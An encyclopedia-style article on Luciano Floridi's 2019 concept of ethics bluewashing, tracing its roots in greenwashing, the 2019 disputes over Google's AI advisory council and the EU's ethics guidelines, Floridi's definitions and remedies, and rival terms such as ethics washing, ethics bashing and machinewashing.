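# Ethics bluewashing: Floridi's concept of cosmetic ethical claims about AI

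## Greenwashing, AI principles and the disputes of 2018 and 2019

Ethics bluewashing is the practice of making misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to make a digital product or the organisation behind it look more ethical than it is. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at the University of Oxford, named the practice in 2019, when companies and governments were publishing many statements of principle about artificial intelligence (AI). He modelled the term on greenwashing, which means making an organisation or product appear more environmentally friendly than it is. Most other writers say "ethics washing", a looser term for using ethical language or ethics committees for appearance, often to avoid regulation. That term was already in use when Floridi's paper came out.

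### Greenwashing and what drives it

The word greenwashing goes back to a 1986 essay by Jay Westerveld, an American environmentalist who was then a student. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, an explainer from the American environmental group NRDC, Westerveld had noticed that a hotel in Fiji asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. Reusing towels also saved the hotel money, and the hotel was expanding near sensitive island ecosystems. The request may have contained nothing false, since washing fewer towels does save water. Guests would be mistaken only if they took this small, profitable gesture as a sign of how the hotel treated the islands in general.

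Floridi cites a more exact definition from Delmas and Burbano, two management scholars at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their paper *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (2011) defines greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. A firm that does only one of these is not greenwashing. A firm can become a greenwasher by letting its performance slip while it continues to advertise, or by starting to advertise a record that was already poor. Delmas and Burbano concentrate on the second route because a company can change its advertising much faster than its environmental performance. They ask why a firm with a poor record would promote it despite the risk of exposure.

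Their main answer is lax and uncertain regulation. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive environmental advertising of a product or service, but no rule covered misleading claims about a firm's environmental performance as a whole. Even where the law applied, the Commission rarely enforced it, bringing 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, none for most of the following decade, and five in 2009. Activists and journalists could expose a firm, but they could damage only its reputation. Even government-backed labels could be wrong, as when ten LG refrigerator models carried the Energy Star label although they used too much energy to qualify.

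Other pressures also act on the firm in this permissive setting. Consumers and investors reward a green image, and a company that sees its rivals announcing green policies may announce one too, for fear of falling behind. Inside the firm, a marketing department that seldom talks to the product developers can accidentally overstate a product's merits. Managers may promise improvements that they fully intend to pay for later, then put off the spending again when the time comes. On this account, some greenwashing involves no plan to deceive anyone. Delmas and Burbano built their framework from earlier research on how firms and people behave and did not measure the drivers against one another, so they rank regulation first by reasoned judgement rather than on statistical evidence.

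### The older meaning of bluewashing

"Bluewashing" already had another meaning when Floridi adopted the term, and the blue referred to the United Nations flag. In July 2000 the UN launched the Global Compact, a voluntary scheme in which companies endorse a set of principles (now ten) for responsible business. The Compact does not bind its members, and the UN has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to monitor them. Critics said that some companies had joined to benefit from the UN's reputation without changing their practices, and they called this bluewashing.

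Floridi distinguishes his own use from this one in a footnote, where he also mentions that the word is used to disparage dubious projects for sustainable water use. He chose blue because no particular colour stands for good practice in digital technology, so it could remind readers that the subject was no longer ecology. Niels van Dijk and colleagues had already applied the word to the digital world in 2018, using it for organisations that adopt privacy measures without adequate checks in order to look more protective than they are. In their usage, blue stood for civil and political rights. "Bluewashing" alone is therefore ambiguous, and "ethics bluewashing" is the safer term for Floridi's idea.

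### The rush of principles

By Floridi's count in 2019, organisations had issued more than 70 sets of recommendations on the ethics of AI alone within two years. He thought that part of the growth fed on itself, since each new declaration put pressure on other companies and public bodies to produce their own or appear to lag behind. This is the competitive pressure that Delmas and Burbano describe among firms with green policies. Floridi also held that the documents differed more in wording than in substance. The abundance worried him all the same, because an organisation could pick whichever principles suited what it was already doing, a practice he named ethics shopping. (A European advisory group on ethics had used the same phrase in 2018 for something else, the relocation of AI work to regions with lower standards.)

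Floridi criticized cosmetic ethics but supported the effort to write principles for AI, and he had helped to write some of these documents. He chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a European forum that proposed five principles for AI in 2018: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. He also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission appointed to draft ethics guidelines and then recommend policy.

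Ben Wagner, a technology policy scholar in Vienna, took a harsher view in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). He argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology had found an easy substitute in ethics. Ethics, he wrote, had become the new "industry self-regulation", meaning rules that an industry sets for itself and enforces itself, if at all. One of his two main cases was the AI company Google DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner recalled a conference panel at which a member of the company's ethics team insisted on how ethically it behaved and blamed the British government for the data sharing.

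His other case was the European Commission's plan for the guidelines that Floridi's group would write. The Commission proposed to base them on the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. When a right is restated as ethical guidance, companies may choose whether to honour it, and the guidance gives people no legal recourse if they don't. The Commission raised the possibility of stricter rules but did not specify when they would come or what they would contain. Wagner concluded that companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission made anything binding.

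Wagner did not want to abolish ethical frameworks. He proposed six minimum conditions for taking one seriously:

- early and regular participation by the people it affects
- a mechanism for independent outside oversight
- openness about how and why decisions come about
- a stable list of values, with reasons for choosing them over others
- no substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights
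- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when the two conflict

His short, provocative essay relies on a couple of examples, and the DeepMind anecdote depends on his memory of a panel, so the essay cannot establish how common the practice was. The conditions are of more lasting use than the anecdote because anyone can check a company's ethics programme against them.

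Wagner used "ethics-washing" in his subtitle and credited it to Chris Marsden, who had spoken at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, so the term is at least a year older than Floridi's. Two disputes in the spring of 2019, both involving Floridi, made the complaint familiar to many non-specialists.

### Google's advisory council

Google published its AI principles in June 2018. On 26 March 2019, Walker (2019), the company's head of global affairs, named eight outside advisers in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They would advise Google on hard questions arising under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Floridi was one of them, and Exeter College, Oxford, confirmed his appointment two days later in *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019). The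 council was to meet four times during 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker did not promise that Google would follow the council's advice or publicly explain any decision to decline it.

The plan lasted nine days. Objections centred on one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) attributed the anger to her views on transgender people and to her organisation's positions on climate change, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined his place four days after the announcement. Almost 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for James's removal, and on 4 April Google dissolved the whole council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

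Floridi had not known in advance who the other members would be. In a statement that Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) reproduced, he called the request for James's advice "a grave error" and said that he had recommended her removal. He did not resign, because he thought the council was a good idea and was not persuaded that "resigning before even trying" was the best course. He acknowledged that he might have to leave later if he could make no difference. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had also stayed on, wrote that the people who had called her naive were right. She was disappointed that Google could neither defend its choice of members nor correct it.

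The campaign against the council was mainly about who sat on it, though the reaction mixed this with a separate complaint that the council lacked power. Common Dreams (2019) quoted the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker praising colleagues for demanding an ethics centred on justice, "not ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". Boing Boing's report, which drew on Kelsey Piper's coverage in Vox, discussed the council's design. It suggested that a better board might meet more often and publish its recommendations, and that Google would then disclose whether it had followed them and why. Google closed the council too early for the episode to show how the company would have treated unwelcome advice, but it does show that Google could create and abolish its outside scrutiny at will.

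### The missing red lines

The second dispute concerned a public body, the Commission's expert group, which had 52 members, 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, reported from interviews with members that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, a developer at the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed to have the term removed. The final guidelines contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refer instead to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

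Klöver and Fanta relied chiefly on two critics, Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC. Pachl attributed the deletion in large part to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so their account lacks the industry's side. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), a blog post published the day after the guidelines came out on 8 April, partly supports their account. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on passages that did not reach the final version, and he shared Metzinger's disappointment with the outcome.

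A passage on long-term risks, including artificial consciousness and systems that escape human control, was cut to a footnote. Klöver and Fanta reported that Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum had threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. This is a single report, and it includes no reply from either of them. If it is right, industry pressure does not explain all the deletions, and some followed from disagreement among the ethicists about which risks were realistic.

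Before the guidelines appeared, in slides for a European Parliament panel on 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) had already defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This definition concerns the effect on regulation, whereas Floridi's bluewashing concerns an organisation's image. Floridi called the obstruction of legislation ethics lobbying. Cosmetic claims and delays to legislation can occur together, but a company may make such claims when no law is planned, and a sincere debate about ethics may still delay a law. Something like this delay seems to have happened inside the expert group. Klöver and Fanta noted that the group had suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the ethics guidelines in time.

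In an op-ed for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on their subject. He dismissed the phrase "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can deserve trust. He wanted binding rules with democratic authority, and a debate led by universities. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders in Paris later that April that technology firms had built an "industry" of ethics washing and were funding academic research to create an illusion of action.

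Floridi judged the same guidelines far more kindly. He regarded them as a benchmark for ethically good AI in the European Union and a partial remedy for the confusion caused by so many rival principles. In his June 2019 paper, he cited the closure of Google's council, the Commission's guidelines and an assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar as examples of the debates behind his list of ethical risks. He disclosed that he had been a member of the council and still belonged to the expert group. He did not call either body ethics bluewashing.

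## Floridi's 2019 definition and remedies

Seven weeks after Google closed its advisory council, Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, described five ways organisations go wrong when they try to turn ethical principles into practice. Ethics bluewashing is one of the five and takes up about a page of the nine-page paper, an editor's letter in *Philosophy & Technology*. The paper offers definitions and advice but no data on how common any of the five practices is. Floridi (2023) gave the same subject a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

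### What the definition covers

Floridi defines bluewashing as the malpractice of making "unsubstantiated or misleading claims" about the ethical values and benefits of something digital, or taking "superficial measures" in favour of them. In either case, the organisation's aim is to appear "more digitally ethical" than it is.

A claim can be unsubstantiated without being misleading, and vice versa. A company that calls its face-recognition system fair but publishes no test results has made an unsubstantiated claim. If it publishes accurate results only for the group on which the system works best, the claim has evidence behind it but still misleads. Superficial measures need not involve a false statement. Floridi's main example is an advisory group that is powerless or not critical enough, and he also mentions sponsorship.

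The definition applies to "digital processes, products, services, or other solutions", so it covers much more than AI. Both companies and public bodies can engage in bluewashing. The definition doesn't cover every false claim by a technology company, however, and a software firm that exaggerates how much of its electricity is renewable is greenwashing, even though its business is digital.

The last part of Floridi's definition, about appearing more ethical than one is, differs from Delmas and Burbano's account, which counts a firm as a greenwasher only if it has a poor record. Floridi compares an organisation's image with its own conduct, so a company with better practices than most can still bluewash by pretending they are better than they are. He also requires a purpose. Delmas and Burbano can count an accidental overstatement as greenwashing, but Floridi's wording seems to exclude it from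 bluewashing.

### A sincere failure and an unproved truth

Suppose a company puts all its engineers through ethics training and wrongly believes that this makes its products fairer. The programme may be superficial in effect, but the company did not adopt it for show, so it is not bluewashing on Floridi's definition. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, use two terms from management research. "Symbol-substance decoupling" means that what an organisation declares does not match what it does, and they give corporate "ethics washing" as an example. "Means-ends decoupling", which describes the training programme, means that people follow the rules but the rules fail to achieve their goal.

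Even if the company began the training honestly, it starts to bluewash if its own tests show that the training made no difference and it keeps advertising the training as proof of fairness. A divided organisation is harder to judge. Cihon and colleagues note that organisations sometimes adopt a certification scheme partly in earnest and partly for show, which may reflect internal disagreement about whether the criteria matter. An ethics team may be sincere while the managers who fund it want only publicity. Floridi writes as if an organisation had a single purpose and gives no rule for deciding whose purpose counts.

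A company might truthfully say that its software treats men and women equally but publish no evidence. The claim is unsubstantiated, so it meets the first half of the definition. But it does not make the company appear more ethical than it is, so the definition, read literally, does not apply. It would apply if the company used the claim to create a false impression of its conduct in general.

Yang and Du (2025), philosophers at Tongji University in Shanghai, draw a similar distinction differently in *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*. They take the concept from Floridi but call it "ethical washing", and they say it has two elements, a hypocritical motive and a false result. A sincere effort that fails lacks the hypocritical motive, and a claim that is true but unproved lacks the false result.

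Outsiders can seldom tell whether a claim made without evidence is true, and motives are even harder to judge. A critic can therefore often show that a claim lacks support but not that it is bluewashing. Floridi's advice is broader than his definition, because he urges any organisation that wants to avoid even the appearance of bluewashing to be transparent.

### Four aims and a fictional hiring tool

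Floridi lists four compatible aims that bluewashing can serve. An organisation may want to distract people from what is going wrong, to mask behaviour it ought to improve and leave it unchanged, to save money, or to gain an advantage, such as goodwill or an edge over competitors. He adds that bluewashing often costs a fraction of what dealing with the problem would.

A hypothetical example shows how the aims fit together. A firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Its staff discover that the software shortlists 30 per cent of qualified men but only 20 per cent of equally qualified women. If 10,000 qualified women apply in a year, 1,000 fewer are shortlisted than would be at the men's rate. Thorough testing would cost the firm £500,000, and repairs and later checks another £1.5 million. The firm instead spends £150,000: £20,000 on a page of principles, £90,000 on publicity and £40,000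 on an advisory board that meets twice a year, cannot see the test results and cannot delay a release.

- **Distraction:** customers and journalists discuss the principles and the distinguished board, and nobody asks for the shortlisting rates.
- **Masking:** the firm seems to have dealt with fairness, while the software goes on ranking women lower.
- **Saving:** the firm has spent 7.5 per cent of the cost of a real solution and kept £1.85 million.
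- **Advantage:** employers who want a fair tool sign contracts that bring the firm £1 million in profit.

A competitor that spent the full £2 million would have much the same brochure but higher costs to recover. If buyers cannot tell the two products apart, the honest firm is at a disadvantage.

Floridi gives three reasons why bluewashing is especially tempting with AI: there are many ethical issues, doing the right thing may be expensive, and people are often unsure what the right thing is. The hiring firm can talk about privacy when someone asks about discrimination, and it has a large expense to avoid. Because people disagree about how to measure fairness, it can probably also find a measure on which its software does well.

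Another reason, according to Cihon and colleagues, is that outsiders struggle to inspect AI systems. A woman rejected by the software cannot tell from her own case that it is biased, since the bias shows only across many applicants. Outsiders cannot observe at all whether the firm tested the software before selling it. Cihon and colleagues call qualities of this second sort "Potemkin attributes", because checking them takes inside information.

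### The other four risks

Floridi defines the remaining risks as follows:

- **Ethics shopping** is choosing or adapting principles to justify what an organisation already does.
- **Ethics lobbying** is using digital ethics to put off, water down or get round laws that society needs, or their enforcement.
- **Ethics dumping** is moving digital research to places where it can proceed in ways that would be unacceptable at home, and importing the results.
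- **Ethics shirking** is doing less ethical work in a given setting the lower one mistakenly thinks the return on it is there.

Josh Cowls, who worked with Floridi at Oxford, called the five risks "ethics gerunds". He suggested that shopping, bluewashing and lobbying are more "distractive", and dumping and shirking more "destructive". Floridi repeats the suggestion but gives no test for telling the two groups apart. The grouping does not rank the risks by harm, since the hiring firm's distraction leaves 1,000 women a year worse off.

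Ethics shopping makes bluewashing easier, and the hiring firm could combine them in four steps:

1. It takes its present software as fixed and asks which principles the software already satisfies.
2. It selects privacy, because it encrypts applications, and human oversight, because a recruiter makes the final decision. It includes fairness too, but defines it as not asking applicants for their sex.
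3. It publicises these principles as widely as it can.
4. It presents the software as ethical because it meets them.

By the end the firm even has evidence for its claims, since it does meet the standard that it wrote for itself.

Floridi thinks that greenwashing combines less easily with ethics shopping than bluewashing does. Yang and Du suggest this is because protecting the environment is a widely accepted basic value, whereas AI ethics still has no comparable point of agreement. But in *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six sets of AI principles, 47 in all, and found a reassuring degree of overlap. If they were right, a company that shops for ethics exploits loose wording more than real disagreement about values.

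Floridi proposes to remedy ethics shopping with a clear, shared public standard, such as the European Commission's guidelines. A company that endorsed them could no longer choose its list of principles, but a common text removes only part of the problem because the company could still interpret "fairness" in whatever way was convenient.

### How the remedies should work

Floridi recommends countering bluewashing with transparency and education, which he regards as the strategy already in use against greenwashing. He adds metrics for comparing products and, in the longer term, certification. He does no calculations himself, but the hiring firm's position shows what the remedies have to change. Bluewashing saves the firm £1.85 million compared with a real repair. If exposure would cost it £5 million in lost business, and it cared only about money, it would bluewash whenever it put the chance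 of exposure below 37 per cent, because 37 per cent of £5 million is £1.85 million. A remedy can raise the chance of exposure, raise the cost of exposure, or make honest work more profitable.

Floridi calls for transparency that is public, accountable and based on evidence. For the hiring firm, this would mean publishing its shortlisting rates for men and women, how it measured them and what it fixed. An honest competitor could then show what it had achieved with its £2 million, and buyers could ask why others had published nothing.

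Economists have a theory of how this pressure might spread. When sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, those with good products do so, buyers grow suspicious of the rest, and eventually all but the worst sellers disclose. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, explain why the process often stops before that point. Sellers publish favourable results, delay or suppress unfavourable ones, and make their products look unnecessarily complicated. Voluntary transparency therefore helps honest firms stand out but is much less effective at exposing firms with something to hide.

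**Education.** Floridi proposes education that includes telling people whether an organisation has put effective ethical practices in place, and which ones. He would also educate members of executive boards and advisory councils, whom an organisation can mislead as easily as the public. Distraction is less likely to work on people who know what to ask, so organisations are less tempted to try it.

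Informed board members still need some power, because the hiring firm's advisers might know exactly which figures to request and be refused them. Floridi and colleagues had gone further in 2018, suggesting ethics committees with internal auditing powers and perhaps a mandatory "corporate ethical review board" for organisations that develop or use AI.

The same 2018 paper describes the proposal for metrics more fully. A new or existing organisation would develop agreed measures of how trustworthy AI products are. Buyers would see the resulting "trust comparison index" alongside the price, and firms would compete on both. The hiring firm could not earn a good score by writing its own principles, because it would not control the measure.

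An experiment by Erlei and colleagues provides some support for simple labels. Participants could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When participants saw each system's accuracy score, but not the quality of its data, they avoided many of the poor systems and performed better. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market. With full information, participants avoided the poor systems but handed over only about 58 per cent of the predictions to systems that were right nine times out of ten. That caution cost them around 20 per cent of their potential earnings.

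These participants were choosing for their own benefit, and their labels were truthful. Employers buy hiring tools, but any harm falls on applicants, so a fairness index would put pressure on the firm only if employers had some reason to care about the score.

Certification means that an assessor confirms a product or organisation meets a stated standard. Floridi hoped that it would eventually make bluewashing "as visible and shameful as greenwashing". According to Cihon and colleagues, certification gives organisations an incentive to meet the standard because they get credit if they do and get caught if they don't. For this to work, they argue, independent assessors should gather their own evidence and repeat their checks, and failure should have serious consequences, but the process should not be so burdensome that good applicants stay away.

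The environmental precedent gives Floridi's hope some support. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of the environmental management standard ISO 14001, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the relevant practices and that companies with those practices tended to perform better. These are correlations, and better-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. A certificate can also be wrong, as Energy Star's was for LG's refrigerators, and a wrong certificate gives a bluewasher better publicity than its own claims would. Fairness was particularly difficult to certify in 2021, when Cihon and colleagues judged that methods for verifying it were still under development.

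### Profit or misjudgement

The four aims make bluewashing look advantageous to a firm. In his conclusion, however, Floridi takes what he calls a Socratic perspective, after Socrates's view that people do wrong out of ignorance. He writes that a malpractice is often "the result of a misjudged solution or a mistaken opportunity", and that the solution is often "more and better information for all". But misjudgement does not seem to explain the conduct of a firm that has saved £1.85 million and won new contracts.

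One way to reconcile the two views is to argue that ethics benefits organisations in the long run. Floridi and colleagues had claimed that it gives them a "dual advantage" by helping them to find uses of AI that society will welcome and to avoid costly mistakes, which they thought amply justified the expense. If so, an organisation that bluewashes has overlooked its own interests. But they also said that the advantage depends on public trust and clear responsibilities. If buyers cannot tell whether a product's ethical problems have been fixed, an organisation that fixes them may never benefit.

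Who receives the information matters more. If the hiring firm's managers think the chance of exposure is 10 per cent when it is really 50 per cent, correcting them gives them a reason to repair the software. If the chance really is 10 per cent, explaining the odds to them again will change nothing. In that case, information helps only if it reaches buyers, journalists or inspectors, who can make exposure more likely.

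Yang and Du favour this second picture. They trace the practice to the pursuit of profit, the public's lack of information, and the high cost of checking companies' claims. They also point out that public demand for ethical AI gives companies a reason to make their AI look ethical, particularly when managers doubt that genuine measures would work.

Misjudgement explains ethics shirking better than bluewashing, because Floridi's definition of shirking includes a mistaken belief, while his definition of bluewashing includes a purpose. He expects information to reduce the malpractices only insofar as they "are genuinely based on misunderstanding and misjudgements". This is a large qualification, because he does not estimate how much bluewashing is a mistake and how much is deliberate.

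### The place of self-regulation

Deliberate bluewashing raises the question of what the law should do. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) compared legislation to the rules of a game, from which players can learn which moves are legal but not which are good. He used "soft ethics" for what an organisation ought to do beyond existing law, without breaking the law or getting round it, and "hard ethics" for moral argument that helps to make or change the law. He thought soft ethics suitable where the law already respects human rights, as it normally does in the European Union, and a mistake where governments disregard them.

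In 2019 Floridi applied the same idea to self-regulation, which he said cannot replace the law but can be "crucially complementary" to it. It can help where no law exists yet, as with experimental augmented-reality products, or where a law needs ethical interpretation, as with the right to explanation under European data protection rules. It can also set higher standards than the law does. A hospital might decline to automate a procedure without human supervision even though it legally could, and a company might give gig workers better working conditions than the law requires.

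On this view, a legal duty would not become voluntary because the hiring firm included it in its principles. Where the law already forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, the firm is complying with the law when it repairs the software. Publishing the test results would be self-regulation if no law requires it.

Floridi called for good legislation and effective enforcement as the answer to ethics lobbying. He worried that lobbying, or even the suspicion of it, would discredit honest self-regulation, and he thought an industry-wide code could help expose such lobbying. He proposed no legal penalty for bluewashing, although he cited Delmas and Burbano, who had named weak regulation as the main driver of greenwashing.

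## Objections, rival terms and Floridi's 2021 verdict on self-regulation

Other writers adopted Floridi's idea more readily than his term for it. In *From What to How*, a review of ethics tools for software developers, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) quoted the full definition of bluewashing in a footnote. They expected bluewashing to remain a risk as long as developers lacked practical guidance, and cited a survey in which 79 per cent of technology workers said they would like some. Guidance would help those workers, but it would do less about companies that want only to look ethical, since they don't lack instructions.

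Two years later, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), an overlapping group that again included Floridi, used the more common term in *Ethics as a Service*. They suggested that influential companies might want to "ethics wash" to keep AI ethics self-regulated and delay legislation. They cited Floridi's 2019 paper for the term, but that paper uses "bluewashing" and treats delaying laws as a separate malpractice, ethics lobbying.

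Yang and Du, writing in Chinese in 2025, explain that they and others drop "blue" from the term because the colour is not intuitively linked to digital ethics in the way green is to ecology. They quote Floridi's definition but omit the words about superficial measures. This shorter version would not cover a powerless advisory board, but they also describe company ethics committees that may exist only for show. They count lobbying among the most common forms of washing, and mention the donations that Google, Amazon, Facebook and other companies made to nearly half of US senators in 2018. Under Floridi's definitions, a donation alone would be neither bluewashing nor ethics lobbying, because it need not involve any claim about ethics.

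"Ethics washing" has had a broad meaning in English too. Ben Green, who edited the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), defines it there as adopting the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. In *Digital ethicswashing*, Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024) reviewed a scattered literature and sorted it into five themes: ethicswashing itself, attacks on ethics, policymaking and regulation, watchdogs, and academia. They suggest that future research examine the process of washing, how people perceive it, and its outcomes.

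They define ethicswashing as creating an impression of ethical AI with no substantive ethical theory, argument or application behind it and no ethicists involved. Floridi's definition is broader in one respect, because a company that appoints eminent ethicists and ignores them can still be bluewashing. His term has nevertheless become less common. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses "ethics-washing" for ethics that serves a company's reputation without binding it, and cites Bietti, van Maanen, and Seele and Schultz for the idea.

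### Ethics bashing and us-washing

Yang and Du observe that when a company's pretence comes to light, the public may lose faith in ethical principles for AI altogether. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti had seen something similar among critics. Her paper *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) uses "ethics bashing" to mean trivialising moral philosophy by equating it with ethics boards, self-governance schemes and stakeholder groups. A person who makes this mistake will conclude from the collapse of Google's council that ethics has failed.

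She traces the habit to three misunderstandings. Critics take ethics for a communications strategy that covers up bad conduct, treat philosophy as a rival to political organising, or dismiss it as ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical solutions. In the longer version, published in *Technology Ethics in Action*, she adds that critics also often set philosophy against law.

She uses surveillance to show what moral inquiry can do. One objection is that people who know they are being watched censor themselves and so develop less freely. Another is that the data may harm them, for instance through discrimination. A third is that covert and unequal surveillance fails to respect people as equals. Someone moved by the first objection might accept personalised job offers if these were empowering and fairly distributed. Someone worried mainly about harm would try to reduce discriminatory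 effects, while someone who sees a denial of respect might want a ban. A legislator choosing among these policies has to weigh the same reasons, so replacing ethics with law does not remove the moral question.

Bietti also criticises company ethics programmes. She complains that firms hire philosophers with little power and select employees who will not question the status quo, and she concludes, by moral argument, that corporate ethics efforts are by and large wrong. Some of the best-known critics of ethics washing are not bashers in her sense. Wagner set conditions for taking ethical frameworks seriously, and Metzinger wanted universities to lead the ethical debate. Her objection is stronger against a loose way of talking than against either of them.

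She also distinguishes the intrinsic value of ethical inquiry from its instrumental value, which lies in results such as reputation or profit. She argues that the more an organisation engages in ethics for such results, the less moral value the process has for society. This creates a difficulty for Floridi, who had told companies that ethics would bring them a "dual advantage". But a job applicant benefits equally from repaired software whether the firm acted out of fear or conscience. Motive matters more for the firm's future conduct, because a firm that cares only about its reputation has no reason to keep asking ethical questions once acting on the answers becomes expensive.

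In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, a comment of March 2026, Harcourt, the interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, makes a different charge against the critics. He accepts the complaint about ethics-washing, which he likens to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor, but rejects the picture of AI as bad and people as its innocent victims. He calls this "us-washing" because it whitewashes people instead of technology. He remembers a note taped to a cash register at a railway station, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who turned smiling into a procedure should not be surprised that they have now built chatbots that "commiserate". He considers consumers no more innocent than producers, since they were drawing up checklists for romantic partners in lonely-hearts columns long before dating websites.

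This "us" includes the cashier, who did not write the note, and the woman rejected by a biased hiring tool, who did not choose the tool. Floridi warned in 2019 that people neglect their ethical duties more easily when responsibility seems distant or spread among many, and he wanted blame and legal liability to fall on the people responsible. Harcourt gives critics a reason to examine their own habits, but his argument does not help them decide whether a particular company has misled anyone.

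### Questions in place of principles

Bietti wants to protect ethics from misuse. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (2022), van Maanen says companies may find ethics easy to misuse partly because academics so often present it as a list of principles. His main example is a 2019 paper in which Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed a new list in response to the surplus of existing ones. Van Maanen doubts that such lists do much in practice, and mentions a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on software engineers' behaviour.

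He finds an older alternative in casuistry, reasoning from particular cases and comparing them with similar ones. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who revived interest in it, had served in the 1970s on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its members came from very different backgrounds but could usually agree on what to do in a specific case, and began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their answers.

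Casuistry still asks what an individual ought to do, which van Maanen considers too narrow a question for problems that arise from the structure of an industry. He therefore takes three questions from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss and adds the last one himself:

- Who does, or could do, what to whom, and for whose benefit?
- When is the right moment to act?
- What makes the existing arrangement seem legitimate, and how does the proposed action relate to that?
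- With whom should one work through these questions?

Anyone who asks these questions about the fictional hiring firm will soon see that the rejected women bear the harm and have no say in the advisory board's work. Asking them can also change whom a campaigner targets. Van Maanen imagines a campaigner who persuades Amazon to stop the environmental damage done by its Echo speakers, only for Google or another company to take its place. The campaigner then has to decide whether to reform one firm or challenge the market it operates in.

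He would call this work politics because he thinks public relations departments would find politics harder to absorb than ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* offers some support, reporting that companies tend to favour words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" and to sideline openly political language. But renaming the work would not stop companies from staging public consultations, which they can do as easily as publishing a list.

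The criticism applies to Floridi's remedy for ethics shopping, a shared public standard, and to his approach of setting principles before turning to practice. It hardly applies to his definition of bluewashing, because that definition compares an organisation's image with its conduct. When he complains about powerless advisory groups, he is already considering who has power over whom.

A year earlier, Morley and colleagues had partially defended principles by comparing them to a constitution, which nobody expects to regulate medical appliances. That answers the complaint that principles are vague, but not van Maanen's doubt about experts who write them at a distance from the people concerned. Van Maanen also thinks a critic may refuse or disrupt a practice without proposing a replacement, whereas Floridi had rejected kinds of ethics that offer no acceptable recommendations.

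### Machinewashing

In 2022, Seele and Schultz, two of the three scholars who wrote the 2024 review, developed a more detailed rival concept, "machinewashing". Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had already used the word in the *Boston Globe* in 2019. Seele and Schultz define it as a strategy of misleading behaviour, in communication or action, about ethical AI or algorithmic systems. An organisation can mislead through words, images, omissions or the algorithm itself. The definition also covers symbolic actions such as covert lobbying and preventing stricter regulation.

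Like greenwashing research, their model traces the practice from its causes to its outcomes, and like Delmas and Burbano they name uncertain regulation as the main external driver. The model centres on five kinds of misleading behaviour, which only partly match Floridi's categories.

| Kind | Example from Seele and Schultz | Place in Floridi's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Words | IBM's claim that its Watson system was "helping doctors outthink cancer" | Bluewashing, if the aim is to look more ethical |
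| Images | The show robot Sophia, which critics say misrepresents AI | Outside it, if the robot only exaggerates what AI can do |
| Omission | Using patent protection as a reason to keep code from outside assessors | Bluewashing if the gap makes a claim misleading; silence alone is doubtful |
| Symbolic action | Ethics boards and in-house philosophers that achieve nothing | Bluewashing through superficial measures |
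| Lobbying | Funding academic research to steer the debate on AI | Ethics lobbying, if it uses ethics to obstruct good legislation |

The concepts differ most clearly on lobbying. A company that openly opposes a law because compliance would be expensive isn't misleading anyone about its ethics, so a concept based on misleading behaviour fits it badly. Floridi treats bluewashing and lobbying separately, which also lets him prescribe a different remedy for each. The combined concept is more useful for studying a company that does both. Seele and Schultz borrow the image of two chessboards, one for self-regulation and one for politics, and propose comparing what firms spend on ethics programmes with what they spend on lobbying against stricter AI rules.

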